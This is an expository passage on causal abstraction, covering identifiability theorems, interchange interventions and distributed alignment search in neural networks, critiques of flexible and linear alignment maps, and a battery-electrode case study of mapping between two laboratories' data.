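X₃'s targets include all the targets of both X₁ and X₂, so X₃ can't be an input anchor. X₁ and X₂ have the smallest sets of targets, so they are the anchors of two factors. The first factor affects X₄ and X₆, the second affects X₅ and X₆, and X₃ feeds into both factors. We can identify the anchors from their arrows, so we don't need to know them in advance.

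Even if we have the right factors, the data don't determine their values, because any invertible recoding of a factor fits equally well if we adjust the functions that take it as input. The third theorem shows that if each factor is a linear function of its inputs and can take real values, only its scale and zero point are undetermined, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The fourth shows that the learned abstraction's error is at most proportional to the training loss if small changes in any mechanism's inputs can't cause arbitrarily large changes in its output.

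For every simulated graph, Saulus and colleagues trained 60 versions of the model and kept the one that best fit the validation data. In simulations that met the assumptions and had at least one set of linear mechanisms, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83, although the theory allows 1. The correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 in the settings reported in detail, and mixing the learned factors lowered it to about 0.6. So the optimiser often failed to find the solution, which the theorems guarantee is unique up to scale and order.

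Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026), in *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, start from a known graph whose nodes are sets of variables, such as the temperatures across an ocean. Each effect depends on its causes only through a low-dimensional summary, the bottleneck. For example, rainfall in West Africa may depend only on whether the Pacific is in an El Niño or La Niña phase. They prove that observational data determine every bottleneck up to an invertible recoding if the noise is additive and each bottleneck is minimal, meaning that different bottleneck values always have different effects.

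Suppose X₁ and X₂ affect a third variable through 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂. The learner might return twice this sum or its exponential, but it couldn't return X₁ alone. Defining the summary by its effect rather than its variance therefore selects one angle from the continuum in the Gaussian example.

A variable can have a different bottleneck for each of its effects. In a simulation by Bing and colleagues, one effect of a two-dimensional variable depended on its distance from the origin, and another depended on its quadrant. A map that replaces this variable with a single high-level variable can merge two states without error if they share the same distance and quadrant. For linear models with ten nodes, recovery of the bottlenecks stopped improving at around 10,000 samples. Choosing too few dimensions lost information, but choosing too many did no harm.

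The other theorems rely on interventions instead. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove that the hidden causal variables can be identified from pairs of low-level records, such as two images of the same scene, taken before and after a random, unlabelled intervention. Images without interventions are not enough to identify them. These before-and-after pairs are different from the paired samples that connect two levels.

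Their theorem requires interventions on every hidden variable separately, which many systems don't allow. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, let each intervention act on an arbitrary subset of the hidden variables and describe how much detail a learner can recover from a given collection of interventions. With too few kinds of intervention, the learner recovers only an abstraction of the hidden model. For example, if every intervention that changes smoking also changes stress, the learner should expect to recover the two only as a block.

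The requirements are stricter if the records before and after the intervention aren't paired. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that for two hidden variables, separate datasets can be enough if each variable has one intervention that cuts it off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. Even then, the data don't determine the order of the variables or the scale of each.

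### Using the theorems when both models exist

These discovery theorems can shorten the search for τ between two existing models, though none of them determines it. Suppose the low-level data determine three factors, each a single continuous number, up to order and continuous invertible recodings. Suppose also that the second laboratory's three variables are recodings of these factors. A continuous invertible function of one number either always rises or always falls. If it rises, it must match each percentile of the factor to the same percentile of the high-level variable, and if it falls, it must match them in reverse. Each pair of factor and variable therefore has only two possible value maps. With three factors, there are 3! × 2³ = 48 candidates for τ, and we can compare all of them with the high-level data.

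The theorems do not establish that the second laboratory records the same factors, so this has to be assumed. The laboratory may have chosen a different summary, such as total cholesterol. It probably did if the factors themselves are reliable and none of the 48 candidates has a low error.

When a high-level variable corresponds to a block of two or more numbers, matching distributions no longer narrows the map to a few candidates. For example, two independent standard Gaussian variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so determining the angle requires paired samples or interventions.

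## Search for a causal model inside a neural network

In the Gaussian example, only paired samples or interventions could determine the angle. A trained neural network supplies both. We can get pairs by running a proposed high-level model on the same inputs as the network, and we can intervene by setting any internal value and letting the rest of the network run. Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that a network's code and weights describe it completely, whereas in causal inference the low-level model only approximates a system that nobody can fully observe. A network is also normally deterministic given its input, so the distribution of inputs takes the place of the noise.

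The high-level model and its correspondence with the network are missing. Most researchers follow what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the "what-then-where" strategy of proposing an algorithm and then searching the network's activations for the algorithm's variables. This requires someone who can propose an algorithm. Saulus and colleagues remark that people can do this for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

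### Swapping parts of the internal state

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the base, replace part of its internal state with the value that part has when the network runs on the source, and compute the output. In the high-level model, we replace one variable in the same way. If the network contains that variable at that place, both models should give the same output.

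Taking the new values from a real input also solves much of the problem of ω. It's unclear which high-level intervention corresponds to setting a hidden unit to 7, but if we set the unit to its value on an input with x = 0, the natural counterpart is do(x = 0). *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, and reports this as the argument for interchange interventions.

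Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs for which the two outputs agree. As an example, take a network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = (x + y)/√2 and h₂ = (x − y)/√2.

The network outputs 1 if √2h₁ is above 0.5, so it computes "x or y". The high-level model has a variable for x, a variable for y and the same output rule. We want to know where the network stores x.

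Let the base input be (1, 0) and the source input be (0, 1). Replacing the base's x with the source's value gives (0, 0), so the output should change from 1 to 0. The hidden states are (0.71, 0.71) for the base and (0.71, −0.71) for the source. Swapping h₁ changes nothing because it has the same value on both inputs. Swapping h₂ turns the base's hidden state into the source's, and the output is still 1. Since neither swap changes the output to 0, neither unit stores x.

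The combination (h₁ + h₂)/√2 does, because it equals x. If we swap only this coordinate, which lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the hidden state becomes (0, 0). The network also reaches this state on the input (0, 0), and it outputs 0 as intended.

With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 pairs:

| What we swap | Correct outputs, all 16 pairs | Correct outputs, the 4 pairs where the output should change |
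|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 12 | 3 |
| h₂ | 12 | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 16 | 4 |

An IIA of 75% is uninformative here, because a network that always outputs 1 would score the same. In its test on the equality task described below, *PLOT* therefore scores pairs that change the variable separately from pairs that don't.

A perfect score doesn't determine the direction either. In this network, any direction between 30° and 60° from the h₁ axis gives 16 correct outputs, because small errors don't change the network's yes-or-no output. If the output were the sum x + y instead, only 45° would give a perfect score.

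### Distributed alignment search

Early applications of causal abstraction to networks assumed that each high-level variable occupied its own group of neurons, and tried many possible groups. They would find nothing in the two-unit network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced the search over groups with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent. It works as follows:

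1. Choose a layer, and choose how many directions to give each high-level variable.
2. Draw a base and a source. Run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer. Rotate the two hidden states, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
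4. Calculate the cross-entropy between the network's output and the recorded answer, which is low when the network gives that answer a high probability.
5. Adjust the rotation to lower the cross-entropy, and repeat from step 2. The network and the high-level model never change.

If the columns of V are the variable's directions, step 3 replaces the base's hidden state with

h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base), where VᵀV = I.

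This is the orthonormality condition from the semantic embedding principle. Here it also ensures that the swap does not change the base's components orthogonal to the chosen directions.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a small network with three hidden layers until it made no mistakes, then looked for two variables, each representing whether one pair matches. With eight directions per variable in a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron groups closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS never got above 0.53. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

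The second test used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails a second that differs from it in a single word. The high-level model had a variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again found a perfect alignment, with 256 directions per variable in the ninth layer.

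Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside the directions they had found, to test whether these merely stored the inputs from which the variable is computed. In the equality network, they couldn't find the identity of the first object there (IIA 0.51, about chance). In BERT, they found the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.98. The directions that seemed to represent entailment in BERT stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could still work out the entailment. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that layer.

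### How this differs from learning a map between two datasets

DAS solves the same kind of problem as the earlier methods, with different things given:

| | Methods for two existing systems | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level model | Known in full, or estimated from samples | Known exactly and deterministic given the input |
| High-level model | A second system with its own model or data | A hypothesis that can be run on any input |
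| Known part of τ | Often the variable map or ω | The maps for inputs and outputs |
| What is learned | How low-level states translate into high-level ones | Which directions of a layer carry each internal variable |
| Loss | Usually a distance between distributions | Mismatch on each individual output |
| Interventions | A short list, often from experiments | Any pair of inputs gives one |

The last row makes the biggest practical difference. From 1,000 inputs we can form a million base-source pairs, and each costs only computing time.

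DAS computes its loss on individual outputs, so it compares the models case by case, which the statistical methods mostly stopped doing. It would therefore detect the mismatch in the earlier two-coin example. If a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1, the average error per case is 1 − IIA. No laboratory can make this comparison with patients, because it would have to rerun a patient's illness with one internal variable taken from another person.

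However, DAS learns only part of τ. It finds the directions that carry a variable, but not which values along them mean 0 and which mean 1, because training only requires the copied values to have the right effect. To read the variable off a hidden state, one still has to fit a value map, for example by recording the coordinates on inputs for which the high-level value is known.

Rubenstein and colleagues' ω maps each low-level intervention to a high-level one, whereas an alignment search starts from a high-level variable and looks for a low-level intervention that implements it. Lorenz and Tull call these upward and downward abstractions, respectively, and argue that the downward form is more fundamental for most of the common definitions.

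### Where to look in the network

DAS requires a choice of layer and number of directions, and a large network has many possible combinations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes part of this search with a version called Boundless DAS. It learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, which sets how much of that coordinate the swap copies from the source. Training therefore determines the number of directions. According to *PLOT*, HyperDAS (Sun et al., 2025) also automates parts of the search. It uses hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the parameters of other networks.

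*PLOT* uses optimal transport to choose where in the network to intervene. It takes a list of candidate sites, such as layers, single neurons or principal components of a layer. For each site and each high-level variable, it performs interchange interventions on the same pairs of inputs and records how the output changes. It then computes a transport plan between the variables and the sites that favors matches with similar recorded changes. For each variable, it swaps the sites with the largest entries in the plan, using a separate set of input pairs to choose how many sites to swap and how strongly. When many sites are irrelevant, a relaxed form of optimal transport can leave them out of the plan.

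Unlike COTA's plans, *PLOT*'s plans match variables to places in the network, so they don't show how values translate. But their cost has a much better basis than ω alone, because *PLOT* measures how each intervention affects the output.

The table compares the method with DAS on three tasks: the equality task, the addition of two four-bit numbers by a small recurrent network, and multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. "Transport, then DAS" uses the plan only to choose the layer or time step, then learns the rotation there. For the addition and multiple-choice tasks, all the searches in the table use principal components, except where DAS learns its own rotation.

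| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Transport over single neurons | 0.993 | 4 s |
| Equality | DAS | 0.997 | 184 s |
| Addition | Transport in two stages | 0.936 | 20 s |
| Addition | Transport, then DAS | 0.991 | 15 s |
| Addition | DAS | 0.991 | 55 s |
| Multiple choice | Transport in two stages | 0.861 | 68 min |
| Multiple choice | Learned mask | 0.857 | 15 min |
| Multiple choice | Transport, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 min |
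| Multiple choice | DAS | 0.896 | 510 min |

Transport seems most useful for choosing the layer. On the last two tasks, switching to DAS was faster and more accurate than continuing with transport. On the multiple-choice task, a simpler baseline that learns a mask over the principal components did about as well as transport alone in less than a quarter of the time.

Transport alone is not always enough, as the two-unit network shows. If the candidate sites are h₁ and h₂, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), then h₁ has the same value on both inputs. The output depends only on h₁, so no weighting of the two swaps can change it. Transport can only combine the candidate directions, whereas DAS can rotate them. On the addition task, using principal components instead of the original coordinates raised the IIA of the two-stage search from 0.792 to 0.936, and a learned rotation raised it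 to 0.991.

Other ideas from the statistical methods haven't been applied in this work. DAS and *PLOT* both fit the average over the pairs they draw, and neither has an adversary like DiRoCA's to make the alignment robust to a change in the inputs.

The proposed algorithm may also be wrong for part of the data, because a network might use one procedure for some inputs and another for the rest. Neither procedure alone would then reach an IIA of 1. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* combines high-level models to make abstractions more accurate, and still measures faithfulness with IIA. The rule for choosing which model applies has to depend only on the inputs. Otherwise, a researcher could choose the better model after seeing each output, and two unrelated models that each match half of the outputs by chance would together match 75%.

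### Unrestricted maps can align almost any network with any algorithm

DAS looks for rotations, but the definition of an abstraction doesn't require τ to be linear. One reason to allow more flexible maps is that a network might store a variable in a curved region of its state space. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the maps are unrestricted, the search always succeeds, whatever algorithm we look for in the network.

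A lookup table illustrates the idea. Suppose every input produces a different hidden state. We can then recode each state as two coordinates, the value of the high-level variable and a serial number for the input. Swapping the first coordinate might produce the combination "value 0, input 17". If the variable is 0 on input 17, this is an ordinary hidden state, and the network gives its usual answer. If it isn't, no input produces the combination, so we can decode it as any unused hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every interchange intervention then succeeds, but only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the decoder.

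The theorem has five assumptions, and the lookup table shows what they are for:

- The inputs can be listed, so that each can have a serial number.
- No two inputs share a hidden state in any layer.
- Every layer has hidden states that produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers are already right.

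Most language models roughly satisfy the first three, and Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights if we ignore rounding.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from data, so they also trained some. Their flexible maps were invertible neural networks with up to ten layers. With these maps, the pattern Geiger and colleagues found on the equality task disappeared. Both equality variables were easy to find in all three layers, and even a network with random weights gave an IIA of over 80%.

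The second test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model completes with "Juana". The algorithm's internal variable records which of the two names comes second to last. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, although a random model can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the network solves the task.

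Sutter and colleagues concede that the map in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting, and one of their experiments supports testing maps on new material. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the IIA on the test sentences was low. The ordinary test set didn't expose this problem because its new sentences used familiar names. A test therefore has to hold out some of the content that a lookup table would memorise, such as names, rather than just random pairs.

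Another reply is to run the same search on a random network and compare, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2023 with rotations. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in a random network of modest size, which they took as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure. But it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Large language models have wide layers too, so this result suggests a more cautious reading.

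The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to perfect alignment only late in training, at about the time the model learned the task, while an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Allowing only linear maps would be a serious drawback if networks often stored variables in nonlinear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that small recurrent networks sometimes do, but that no such variable was known in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that such variables are rare, because most searches have looked only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, but offer no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity otherwise.

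### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trace a dispute about linear maps to a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, which described swaps that combine two directions in a network's hidden state. Activity along the first direction varies between inputs but has no effect on the output. Activity along the second affects the output, but the direction stays inactive on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two can use the difference in the first to activate the second. The output then changes as the high-level model predicts, although the network never uses this route by itself, and the paper called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so relying on such directions isn't a fault in itself.

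The two-unit network supports the reply. Its output depends only on h₁, but the swap along (1, 1)/√2 works only because it reads h₂, the unit that distinguishes x from y. The result is still exactly the hidden state we would get by changing x in the input, so it isn't illusory.

*Parasite Features* describes a problem that this reply doesn't solve. Suppose a language model has a unit g with no connections to later layers. Its value is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. Another unit, n, is negative when the next verb should be singular and positive when it should be plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). Both continue with "is".

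We can now test the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. We use the coordinates g and n − g, which are an invertible linear recoding of the two units. Swapping the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's changes g from −1 to 1 and keeps n − g at 0. This forces n to become 1, and the model now continues with "are". The intervention on gender seems to control the verb only because the choice of coordinates connected two unrelated units.

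A rotation makes this harder but not impossible. When we swap along a single direction, n can change by at most half of the difference in g. Here n can change by at most 1, which only brings it to the boundary between singular and plural. If n had started at −0.5, a rotation could have moved it across. Sutter and colleagues prove that misleading linear maps exist under fairly mild conditions on how the hidden states cluster, and that misleading rotations exist under stricter conditions.

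*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the related danger that interventions may push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Looking for such states wouldn't expose the swap above, because an ordinary sentence about "the women" would also produce (1, 1). Changing the input from "man" to "woman" would expose it, because the verb stays singular.

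In real models, Sutter and colleagues searched with a rotation followed by a free linear recoding of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found directions through which the subject's gender appeared to control the verb's number. This algorithm is implausible, and the model's ordinary output already contradicts it. Their other case is more worrying because the hypothesis is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. Searches with rotations had failed to find this variable, but Sutter and colleagues found it with their slightly more flexible map. Under that map, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, would change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

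Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, where the model does use the variable, the two could be aligned.
- The same information about the carry could be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need.
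- When Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates from the hidden state, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%.

The last result is only suggestive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, removing a variable that the network depends on usually hurts its performance more. In the two-unit network, removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 makes the output depend on y alone, and the network then gets one of its four inputs wrong.

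## Test the learned map and put it to use

A map between two datasets can fit well and still be wrong, like the carry map in Llama. Its user usually can't test it by rerunning the system with one part swapped or removed, but several checks need only ordinary data.

### Checks before relying on a map

The test set for a learned map should contain whole interventions that were held out of training. Rows collected under one intervention come from the same distribution, so a test on randomly chosen rows mostly measures sampling noise. Suppose the right map is Y = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the only intervention in the data raises both by 1. The wrong map Y = 0.8X₁ + 0.6X₂ gives the same variance and the same rise of 1.4, so held-out rows can't reveal the error. Testing on a held-out intervention that raises only X₁ would reveal it, because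 the wrong map predicts a rise of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The held-out intervention has to act on something the training interventions didn't act on. In COTA's smoking experiment, no intervention set cancer, so a map that drew diagnoses at random would have passed every test. Every part of the fit, including bin boundaries, estimated mechanisms and tuning weights, also has to be done without the held-out data. Listing the error for each held-out intervention separately helps too, because leaving out the largest dose tests extrapolation but leaving out a middle one doesn't.

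An error of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the errors that a perfect map and a useless map would have. To estimate the error of a perfect map, we can split the high-level sample for one intervention in half and measure the distance between the halves. If each half has 100 people and the cancer rate is 0.5, the two rates typically differ by about 0.06, so data like these can't distinguish a map with an error of 0.05 from a perfect one. For a useless map, we can measure the error of one that ignores its input.

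Two other baselines test the causal part of a method. Fitting a separate map to each intervention shows whether sharing information between interventions helps. Fitting one map between the averaged distributions shows whether it matters which intervention produced which data. If the variables have names and units, a map written by hand is also a useful baseline. If it does as well as the learned map, learning one was unnecessary.

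In a simulation we know the true map and can measure how far the learned map is from it. The simulation should have as many variables, interventions and samples as the real problem. If the learned map has a low error but is far from the true map, the data don't determine the map. If its error is well above that of the true map, the optimiser has failed. A simulation built on the method's assumptions can't show whether the real system meets them.

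Using more starting points also makes the search more likely to find the best map. If one start in ten reaches it, ten starts will all miss it about a third of the time, and fifty will all miss it about once in 200. If several maps tie but give the same answer to the user's question, it doesn't matter which one is used.

One way to check ω is to reassign some of its pairs and refit the map. If the error hardly rises, the data contain little evidence for the original pairing. In their tests of DiRoCA, Felekis and colleagues reassign interventions only to others of the same complexity, which keeps the mistakes realistic. The test is weak when there are few interventions. Three one-to-one pairs allow only six pairings, so the original would have the lowest error by chance one time in six. With five pairs, that falls to one in 120. Corrupting ω without refitting instead measures how much damage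 a wrong pairing would do to someone already using the map.

### Two laboratories that coat battery electrodes

Most of the real-data evidence for these methods comes from one application, coating electrodes for lithium-ion batteries. A machine spreads wet slurry through an adjustable gap, and the coating then dries. The dry mass per unit area, called the mass loading, determines the battery's energy density. Experienced staff set the gap by hand, and measurements are expensive, so two laboratories that have studied this step would both gain from pooling their data.

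The French laboratory, LRCS, took eight measurements for each of 82 combinations of settings. Zennaro and colleagues keep only the measurements made with the slurry composition that the other laboratory used and a gap of 75, 100 or 200 micrometres. This leaves 64 measurements, presumably from eight combinations. Zennaro and colleagues also drop the slurry's viscosity and its ratio of solids to liquid as variables, so any effect these have becomes noise.

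The Warwick Manufacturing Group recorded one coating machine for about three hours and measured the loading at 800 positions. Zennaro and colleagues average the 100 central positions into two values. They also extrapolate the loading for gaps of 75 and 200 micrometres, which Warwick did not measure, using a Gaussian process that assumes a linear trend. The result is 239 samples at six gaps.

The Warwick model is the low-level one because it has more positions and more gap settings. Its gap affects two loadings, while the gap in the French model affects one. Once the loadings are sorted into five bins, the joint gradient method has to learn two value maps, one from six gap settings to three and the other from 25 pairs of loadings to five single loadings. Zennaro and colleagues ran the method from 50 starting points for each of 12 combinations of tuning parameters and kept the result with the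 lowest error.

The learned gap map is close to deterministic. It sends 75 to 75 and 200 to 200, and keeps the gaps in between roughly in order. This is less reassuring than it looks, because 75 and 200 are the only settings the two datasets share, and they are the ones Warwick never measured. Zennaro and colleagues warn that other maps, which permute both the gaps and the loadings, can fit almost as well. They prefer this one because equal gaps ought to match. The loading map is harder to interpret, partly because many pairs of loadings never occur.

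### Predicting a missing setting

To test whether the map is useful, Zennaro and colleagues remove one gap setting from the French data, fit a linear regression to the rest and predict the loading at the missing setting. They do this for each of the three settings, with and without translated Warwick data. Felekis and colleagues repeat the test with COTA. The table gives the mean squared errors.

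| Training data | Test data at the missing setting | Joint gradient method | COTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | French | 1.86 ± 1.75 | 1.40 ± 1.39 |
| French, plus all translated Warwick data | French | 0.22 ± 0.26 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| French, plus translated Warwick data without the missing setting | French and translated Warwick | 1.22 ± 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.55 |

The loading is counted in bins, so an error of 1.86 is a typical miss of 1.4 bins out of five, and 0.22 is about half a bin. The translated data help most when they cover the missing setting. The last row comes from a different test set, so we can't compare it directly with the others.

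COTA has the lower error in every row, but the columns aren't strictly comparable. The two methods' errors differ even in the first row, which uses no translated data and so can't be affected by the map. Something else must have changed, perhaps the preprocessing or the regression. When the translated data cover the missing setting, the joint gradient method's error is 88% lower than in its own first row, and COTA's is 86% lower. Other versions of COTA gave errors between 0.13 and 0.20 in that case, a wider range than the gap between the two methods.

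A bigger problem is that the setting held out of the regression is still used to learn the map. Both papers describe learning the map from all the settings, and neither mentions relearning it without the held-out one. So when the regression predicts the French loading at 200 micrometres, the translated Warwick data have already been fitted to the French results at 200, which could account for some of the improvement. A cleaner test would take the gap map from the labels in micrometres and learn only the loading map, using the two remaining settings.

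The regression can also fail to detect a badly wrong map. Suppose a map reverses both the gaps and the loadings, so that a thin coating at a gap of 75 becomes a thick coating at a gap of 200. If the loading rises roughly in a straight line, the translated points still lie close to that line, and the predictions get only slightly worse.

Neither paper compares its learned map with one written by hand, which would be easy here. Both laboratories measure the gap and the loading, and the preprocessing converts them to the same units, so somebody could average Warwick's two loadings, sort the result into the French bins and pool the data. Without this comparison, we don't know whether learning the map added anything.

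COTA's abstraction errors are another reason for doubt. With the Hamming cost, its Jensen-Shannon error is 0.220, barely below the 0.228 for independent plans, so the causal term makes almost no difference. The map used for the regression results has the ω-based cost and an error of 0.379. It predicts well despite this large error, so the regression is probably not a sensitive test of the map.

Felekis and colleagues tested DiRoCA on the same data with noise added to every test sample. They report an error of 268.4 ± 141.8 for the best-performing radius, 297.2 ± 167.8 for the theorem's radius and 320.2 ± 148.2 for the non-robust version. The best radius gives a 16% lower error than the non-robust version, a difference of about a third of the spread. Their paired tests can detect a consistent difference smaller than the spread, but they had so little data that they set aside only a tenth of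 it for testing. If they used the same 64 French samples, that is six or seven measurements. As in the simulations, the error measure may also favour maps with small weights. Artificial noise is a better stand-in for poor measurements than for data from another factory.

When Felekis and colleagues wrote the COTA paper, they knew of no public real-world dataset besides the electrode data that anyone had used to learn an abstraction. The 2026 DiRoCA paper uses the electrode data again, and its other large test takes the high-level values from a neural network rather than from a second set of measurements. So the evidence from two real laboratories is one case study with about 300 samples, some of them extrapolated, and the three papers that analyse it share an author. Zennaro and colleagues call it a proof of concept. None of the three papers reports using a map to predict the result of a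 new experiment and then running that experiment. The French laboratory could do this by coating an electrode with a gap of 150 micrometres, which only Warwick has measured, and comparing the loading with the prediction.

### Carrying decisions between levels

People often want a map so they can choose an action in one model and carry it out in the other. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. Felekis and colleagues cite *Causally Abstracted Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zennaro and colleagues, 2024) as an application of abstraction to such problems. The abstraction error limits how much reward someone can lose by carrying a decision from one model to the other, but even when the error is low, the best action in one model may not correspond to the best action in the other.

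Suppose the high-level model's average reward is within ε of the true one for every low-level action. The action it recommends then has a true average reward at most 2ε below the best, because the model's estimate can be ε too high for the recommended action and ε too low for the best one. If the recommended action's predicted reward exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2ε, it is truly the best action. For example, suppose two treatments have true cancer rates of 0.30 and 0.33, and the high-level model predicts 0.32 and 0.31. Each prediction is off by only 0.02, but the model recommends the second treatment, whose true cancer rate is 0.03 higher.

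If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance for an action is an upper bound on its ε. The guarantee requires the worst case over actions, because an average error of 0.05 over ten actions could mean an error of 0.5 on the recommended action and zero on the other nine.

Even an abstraction with no error can leave out the best action, because the high-level model may have no counterpart for it. In the tar chain, making everybody stop smoking lowers the cancer rate to 0.20. If doctors could remove tar directly, the rate would fall to 0.10. The two-variable model can't represent this treatment, so people who use it won't find the better option.

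A wrong map that fits without error can be worse. When the cancer rates were 0.3 and 0.7, a map that reversed both codes fitted perfectly. Using this map to translate both the goal and the action still leads to the correct choice, because the two reversals cancel. But suppose the second laboratory knows that C′ = 1 means cancer and uses the map only to translate the action. It finds that S′ = 0 is best, which the map wrongly translates as smoking. The remedy is to fix the outcome's code before learning whenever its meaning is known, because a reversal of the smoking code alone is easy to detect.

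Translated data can also replace some direct trials, at least early on. Suppose an action's success rate, as estimated from translated data, has a bias of 0.05. If the true rate is near 0.5, an estimate from 100 direct trials has a standard error of 0.05. With many more direct trials than that, adding the translated data with full weight would make the estimate worse.

### Merging datasets that cover different parts of a system

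The battery papers translate one dataset into the format of another, and both datasets cover the whole coarse model. Often no single detailed study does. Schooltink and Zennaro describe a forest in which predators and hunting affect deer and squirrels. One available model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer, but not hunting. Neither can be abstracted to the full coarse model, because Rischel's definition requires the variable map to reach every high-level variable.

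Their causal embeddings drop this requirement. The modeller selects the high-level variables that a detailed model describes, and the variable map need only cover those. The value maps must still cover every value of the selected variables. Several detailed models can then map into different parts of one coarse model. In the forest example, one map leaves the deer variable unchanged and the other combines red and fallow deer, so both datasets then have the same deer variable.

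Schooltink and Zennaro connect this to the marginal problem, which is to find the joint distribution of X, Y and Z from one dataset containing X and Y and another containing Y and Z. If the datasets share no variables, they contain no information about how the variables in one depend on those in the other, and even sharing some may not be enough. Neither forest dataset contains both hunting and wolves, so the pooled data can't show whether hunting matters less where wolves already keep deer numbers low. The causal version of the problem is therefore to find all the joint models consistent with the separate ones. Embeddings extend it to shared variables recorded at different levels of detail.

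If red deer eat far more berries than fallow deer, combining the two species carries the same risk as adding LDL to HDL, because the mix of species may differ between the two studies.

Hidden common causes also make it harder to learn an embedding from data. If people hunt both deer and squirrels, for example, hunting is a hidden common cause in a model that omits it. COTA, DiRoCA and Abs-LiNGAM assume there are no hidden common causes, and Felekis and colleagues warn that without this assumption the data may not determine some of COTA's causal constraints. The joint gradient method allows hidden common causes, but it needs complete models, so researchers can't use it while they are still assembling the coarse model from parts.
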